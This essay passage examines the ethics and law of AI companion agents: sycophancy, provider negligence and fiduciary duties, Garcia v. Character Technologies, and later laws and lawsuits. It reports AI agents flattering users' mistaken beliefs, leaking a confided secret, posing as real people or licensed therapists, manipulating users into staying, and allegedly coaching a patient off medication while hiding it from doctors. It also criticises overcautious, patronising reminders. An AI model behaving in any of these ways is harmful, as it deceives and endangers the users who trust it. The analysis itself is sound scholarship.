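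Sad users may need accurate answers the most. Suppose a widower writes that his wife would have lived if he had given her vitamin C. An agent that has learned to comfort people by agreeing with them might confirm this and leave him blaming himself. A warmer and more accurate reply would tell him clearly that vitamin C would not have saved her, and acknowledge how much he wishes he could have done something.

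An agent can be both warm and accurate in the same reply, even if the two conflict in training. People who write warm messages often avoid disagreement, and a model that learns from those messages can pick up both habits. A developer could reward warmth only in replies that a separate grader has found accurate. In Huang and colleagues' results, models that flattered more also tended to defer more to users' mistaken beliefs, but the correlation was only moderate (0.58), so developers should test for each fault separately.

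Making an agent colder would not necessarily solve the problem either, since the sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments influenced participants just as much when their tone was neutral.

### Protecting people without talking down to them

Some rules that protect users can also insult them. Under Huang and colleagues' code, an agent should make clear that it is an AI when a user expresses love for it. This could help someone who has begun to believe that a person is writing to him. But a woman who has known for two years that her companion is software could reasonably feel patronised if it reminded her every time she wrote "love you". The reminder would also break the rule against condescension, because it explains something she has shown she understands.

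Huang and colleagues treat each requirement as a default that an informed adult may override, for instance by asking for a role-play. They also want the agent to step out of character if the user shows signs of dependence, even during a role-play the user requested. This is hard to apply because an affectionate message can be a sign of dependence or just part of the role-play. An agent that treats every such message as a sign of dependence will spoil the experience for people who are in no danger.

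Advice to talk to other people has the same weakness. It may help someone who has not left the house for a week, but a widower who has just come home from dinner with his daughter may feel that the agent is trying to get rid of him. An agent should therefore find out what support he already has before recommending more. It could ask whether he has been able to talk to anyone about his wife, and keep listening if he has.

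The strength of the response should also depend on who the user is and what is at stake. Manzini and colleagues mention pop-up notices for adults after long sessions and firmer time limits that parents can set for children. An adult who does not need a notice can dismiss it in a few seconds. Ending the conversation against her will could leave her alone at a bad moment, so a provider would need much better evidence of danger to justify it.

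If a user has considered and rejected the agent's concern about how much she uses it, the agent should normally drop the subject. It may raise the subject again if something changes, such as when she mentions that she has started missing work to keep talking. Raising it every evening would teach her to hide how much she uses the agent, and the provider would then know less about whether she needed help.

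## Who answers for an agent's conduct

A developer can write a rule against repeating what users confide, train its agent on that rule, and still release an agent that reveals a user's secret. That user will want someone held responsible. An agent cannot pay compensation or lose its job, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies, and several of them may have shaped what the agent did.

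### The company behind the agent

Earp and colleagues describe relationships with AI agents as "layered" because the user talks to the agent but usually also has a commercial relationship with the provider. They compare this to medical care, where a patient who sees a doctor may also depend on an insurance company whose interests differ from both the patient's and the doctor's. But an insurer has less influence than a provider. It can refuse to pay for a treatment, but it doesn't decide what the doctor says. A provider decides whether an agent is friendly, professional or flirtatious, what it can do with the user, and when to switch it off.

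The provider can also change the terms of the relationship, for example by charging for conversations that used to be free or limiting how long people can talk without a subscription. It knows a great deal about the user, who may not know which other companies receive the data. Because the provider profits from continued use, it has reason to make the agent seem responsive. But Earp and colleagues point out that it may also abandon users who depend on the agent if it could make more money using its computers for something else.

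Some agents have no provider with this much control. People can download an openly available model, adjust it and run it on their own computers, where its developer can no longer change it or see what it writes. Responsibility should lie with whoever controls the agent. If a man instructs such a model to act jealous and gives it to his girlfriend as a companion, he should answer for that behavior, rather than the developer.

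### A secret that nobody told the agent to reveal

Suppose Leila and her husband Tomas share a household assistant. She tells it about a job interview in another city but hasn't told Tomas. When he asks for help planning their summer, the assistant suggests waiting until Leila hears about the job. Nobody instructed it to tell him. Some philosophers hold that only people can disrespect someone. If they are right, the assistant has not wronged Leila, but its provider may have.

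On one view, whether the provider betrayed Leila depends on what it intended. If it had designed the assistant to pass secrets between spouses because the resulting quarrels kept people talking, it would have betrayed her much as a gossiping friend would. But the provider did not intend this, so on this view nobody betrayed her. That is hard to accept when the company invited her to confide in its product. This view would also give providers a reason not to find out what their agents do.

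Another answer is that the provider was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. American lawyers sometimes express reasonable care through a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost is lower than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a million couples share an assistant, and each couple has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year that it leaks a secret, causing $1,000 of harm on average. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. If the provider could prevent the leaks by keeping separate memories for $200,000 a year, it is negligent if it doesn't.

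The formula works less well if Tomas is delighted about the interview and Leila loses nothing. *L* is then close to zero, even though she had a right to decide when to tell him. Negligence law mostly compensates people for harm, so it tends to miss wrongs that cause no harm.

The provider might also be at fault for what it trained the assistant to do. If it rewarded replies that users rated as personal and helpful, Tomas may well have rated this one highly. Leila was not in the conversation, so the training did not take her objection into account. Because the person who hears a secret is the one who rates the reply, training on ratings can encourage an agent to reveal secrets. Knox and colleagues describe a related fault, in which designers put what a user wants now ahead of what he wants on reflection, like someone who hands a cigarette to a smoker trying to quit. They also note that the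 makers of XiaoIce, a companion app, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

This answer has the advantage of explaining why the agent will probably do the same thing again. But every training target leaves something out, and a provider can hardly be at fault for every omission. It is at fault if it had reason to expect the omission to hurt people and could have chosen a better target. Choosing a bad target under those conditions is a kind of negligence, committed months before anyone spoke to the agent. Negligence is therefore the most useful of the three answers in ordinary cases, as long as courts and regulators examine how the provider trained its agent as well as the harmful reply. A provider can be responsible without intending harm, though intent makes the wrong worse.

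Legal liability does not always depend on fault. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer has to compensate people injured by a defective product even if it was careful, partly because it profits from the product and can spread the cost across its customers. Whether an agent counts as a "product" therefore matters a great deal in court.

### A fiduciary's duty of loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must put another person's interests first because that person has entrusted them with power or private information. In 2016 the American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty towards their users. The idea fits AI advisors even better than it fits search engines or social networks, because people tell an advisor their problems and act on its answers.

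A duty of loyalty would forbid a provider from having its AI financial advisor favour products that pay the provider a secret commission, or from using what a man said about his loneliness to sell him a subscription. It would also provide a remedy where negligence law does not, because courts can order a disloyal fiduciary to hand over its profits even if the client lost nothing. A provider that sold a user's secret could therefore have to give up the money even if the buyer never used the secret.

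In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection to treating companies as fiduciaries for their users. A company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns more when users stay longer or reveal more, its directors would have to serve two parties with opposed interests. Khan and Pozen doubted that companies built on advertising could be meaningfully loyal to users, and worried that the respectable title of fiduciary would protect a business model that lawmakers ought to change.

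Balkin replied that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority. The reply has merit, since law firms and private hospitals also make money while owing duties to clients and patients. But a law firm does not normally earn more by getting its clients to confide in it at all hours. The duty is demanding but workable for an advisor that users pay for directly. If advertising funds the advisor, a court would have to either forbid much of the business or interpret loyalty so weakly that it hardly protected anyone.

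The duty of loyalty is also easier to apply to advice than to companionship. A court can ask whether a recommendation served the client's aims, but it would struggle to decide whether loyalty to a contented widower requires his AI companion to encourage him to go out more.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known lawsuit over a companion app concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. In her original filing, *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024), she accused developers of deliberately giving AI systems human qualities to blur fiction and reality.

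TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role* quotes Garcia's allegation that the app had presented itself to her son as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover". According to her amended complaint, he began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked to characters including a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mainly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*. One told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful, and his conversations with another became sexual. Over the following months he withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a human therapist, who did not know about the app.

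Garcia also alleged that, shortly before the boy died, a character asked him to "come home" to it. A reviewer who hadn't seen the earlier conversations would find nothing wrong with those words. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". If her account is right, the app had plenty of information about the boy.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In the *Order* (2025) of 21 May, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of it proceed. At this stage an American court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would support a lawsuit, so Judge Conway did not decide whether the app had posed as anyone or caused the death.

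The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at this stage, to treat the characters' output as speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why words put together by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when an AI system selects what to remove from a website.

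Her reasoning creates a difficulty for providers. A company that wants to avoid blame may stress that nobody chose the agent's words, but the fewer human choices lie behind those words, the weaker the case for protecting them as the company's speech. The argument from listeners' rights partly avoids this difficulty, since people may have a right to receive text that nobody wrote. Higher courts have not yet settled the matter.

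### Defective product or misconduct in a role

Some of Garcia's claims treat the app as a badly designed product, while others concern how the characters behaved in the roles they played.

| Claim | What Garcia alleged | Main concern | Ruling in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | No check of users' ages, human mannerisms, no way to exclude indecent content | Product | Could proceed, for design defects only |
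| Failure to warn | She would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers | Product | Could proceed |
| Negligence | The defendants released an app they knew to be risky | The company's care | Could proceed |
| Negligence through breach of a child-protection statute | Characters simulated sexual activity with a minor | Conduct as a lover | Could proceed |
| Deceptive trade practices | Characters claimed to be real people or mental health professionals | Conduct as a person or therapist | Could proceed |
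| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants' conduct was outrageous | Conduct | Dismissed |

The product claims could proceed only as far as they arose from defects in the app. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. Judge Conway cited a Florida court's ruling that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product because the plaintiff blamed the app's design, not any idea it expressed, for distracting a driver. Under this approach, a missing age check is a possible defect, but a character's request for faithfulness is not one by itself.

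The line between design and expression is harder to draw for an agent than for a ride-hailing app. If a company trains a model so that its characters are possessive, each possessive message is expression, but the tendency to write such messages results from design. A plaintiff could try to prove the tendency by testing the agent many times, as researchers do, instead of relying on one painful message. Judge Conway did not have to decide whether such evidence would be enough.

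In her negligence claim, Garcia argued that the company owed her son a duty of care because it had a special relationship with him. Judge Conway found no authority for this. Florida courts impose such a duty on a hospital because it has custody of its patients, and an app does not have custody of its users. But Florida law also recognises a duty when someone's activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and that person can control the risk, and the alleged facts met that test. This duty arises from releasing something risky, so it would be the same whether the characters acted as lovers or as tutors.

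The court came closest to recognising a role, such as therapist, when it considered the deception claim, but Judge Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son believed the therapist characters were licensed. The claim survived because she alleged that he believed the characters were real. The emotional distress claim failed because such claims in Florida typically require offensive physical contact, which a chatbot cannot make, and because the alleged conduct was aimed at the son while his mother was claiming for her own distress. It did not fail because the alleged treatment was acceptable.

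On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google before a jury heard the case (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that Character.AI and Google admitted no liability. Garcia's allegations therefore remain unproven, and the ruling of May 2025 does not bind other courts. Before the settlement, Character.AI had stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

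A provider can also become unable to pay. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported in October that Character.AI was bankrupt. If so, anyone with a new claim has more reason to pursue the companies that supplied its technology. Judge Conway had allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable for a component of the app and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies. Google denied creating, designing or managing any part of the app, and the settlement left that dispute undecided.

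### Lawsuits since the settlement

Most of the later cases concern ChatGPT rather than a companion app. The California Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (February 2026) brought together lawsuits from several counties, including one by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, describes the lawsuits in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o. Coordination reduces repeated work before trial and is not a ruling on the merits of the cases.

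Some plaintiffs explicitly make claims about an agent's role. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had effectively practised medicine without a licence by planning how she should come off her medication, and that it had encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors. A doctor who did this would have failed the patient even if every statement about the medication were correct.

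IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the same parents also cite OpenAI's published rules against the company. They argue that its Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. They infer that OpenAI knew how to set a hard limit and chose not to set one for medical advice. The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI made a choice, but that choice was not necessarily careless. A ban on all discussion of medication would also have stopped the nurse from getting her answer about a painkiller. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the woman had used a model it has since discontinued.

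Eight US states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. They mainly accuse the company of describing its products as safe when they were not, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and builds dependence. Deception claims depend heavily on what a company promised, so a provider that treated its users just as badly but promised nothing would be harder to sue on these grounds.

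OpenAI disputes the product theory, arguing in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November, it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

As of December 2026, no jury appears to have returned a verdict on how a chatbot treated a user. The nearest verdict came in March, when a California jury awarded a young woman $6 million for harm from the addictive design of Instagram and YouTube. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, but he was deciding only whether it had to wait for related state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). After the Garcia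 ruling, the legal scholar Eric Goldman warned that early successes might give plaintiffs "false hope" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*), and later events have not ruled this out.

### Laws about companion agents

Lawsuits usually begin after someone has been badly hurt, but legislators can set duties in advance. The table compares four sets of rules that take different approaches. For China, it covers the draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025, not the final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026.

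| Law | Harm it reaches | Harm it largely misses |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Mistaking an agent for a person, suicide risk, some sexual content for minors | Manipulation and bad treatment of adults who know it is an AI |
| New York, companion law | Suicide risk, forgetting that the agent is not human | The same, and most harm from general assistants |
| China, draft rules | Emotional manipulation, dependence, obstructed goodbyes | Dependence that nobody designed for, tactless or condescending help |
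| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Small pressures, insults and careless remarks |

California's SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, its operator must make clear that it is not. Operators must also have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

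The statute also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from giving known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A character that asked a 14-year-old to be faithful to it might break neither requirement. An earlier version of the bill required operators to take steps against encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The law enacted in 2025 allows a companion to make an adult feel guilty for leaving, as long as the adult knows that it is software.

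People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl included a claim under this law in a suit against Google, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. They allege that Gemini diagnosed her with psychological disorders and coached her to hide her distress from her family. The claim may test whether a general assistant counts as a companion chatbot. The statute exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and the girl was evidently using Gemini for something else, so the parents have a reasonable argument that the law applies.

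New York defines AI companions more narrowly, as systems that remember earlier interactions, ask emotional questions unprompted, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The law also excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so it may not cover a general assistant that has become somebody's confidant. Operators of AI companions must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, and must remind all users, including adults, that the companion is not human. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

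China's draft came much closer to regulating the relationship itself. It barred providers from designing their products to replace social contact or induce dependence, and from emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health. Providers of emotional companionship would have to let users leave easily and stop promptly when asked, which would rule out most of the pleas in the farewell experiments. They would also have to give notice before withdrawing a feature, which Replika's users did not get.

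The draft expected providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to have a person take over when someone expressed an intention to die. Such monitoring could save lives, but it also gives companies, and potentially the authorities, detailed knowledge of people's worst moments. The ban on dependence as a design goal is also weaker than it looks, because a company that trains for high ratings and gets dependent users as a side effect could truthfully say that dependence was never its goal.

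The European Union avoids part of this problem. Article 5 of its AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, if they impair informed decisions and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble adds that the provider need not have intended the harm and that harm may accumulate over time. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Regulators can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

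The threshold of significant harm limits what the ban can do. A companion that keeps a user talking for another 90 seconds has influenced her but hardly harmed her significantly. A regulator would have to show that many such conversations had together led to lost sleep, money or friendships. It would also have to show that the technique was "purposefully" manipulative, which would be difficult if the agent learned it in training and no employee knew.

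None of these provisions was written for a case like Leila's. China's draft came closest, because it would have barred providers from giving users' conversations to third parties without consent. A court would still have to decide whether her husband, who shares the account, is a third party. In California or New York she would have to rely on privacy or negligence law, and a judge would probably begin by asking what harm the disclosure had caused her.
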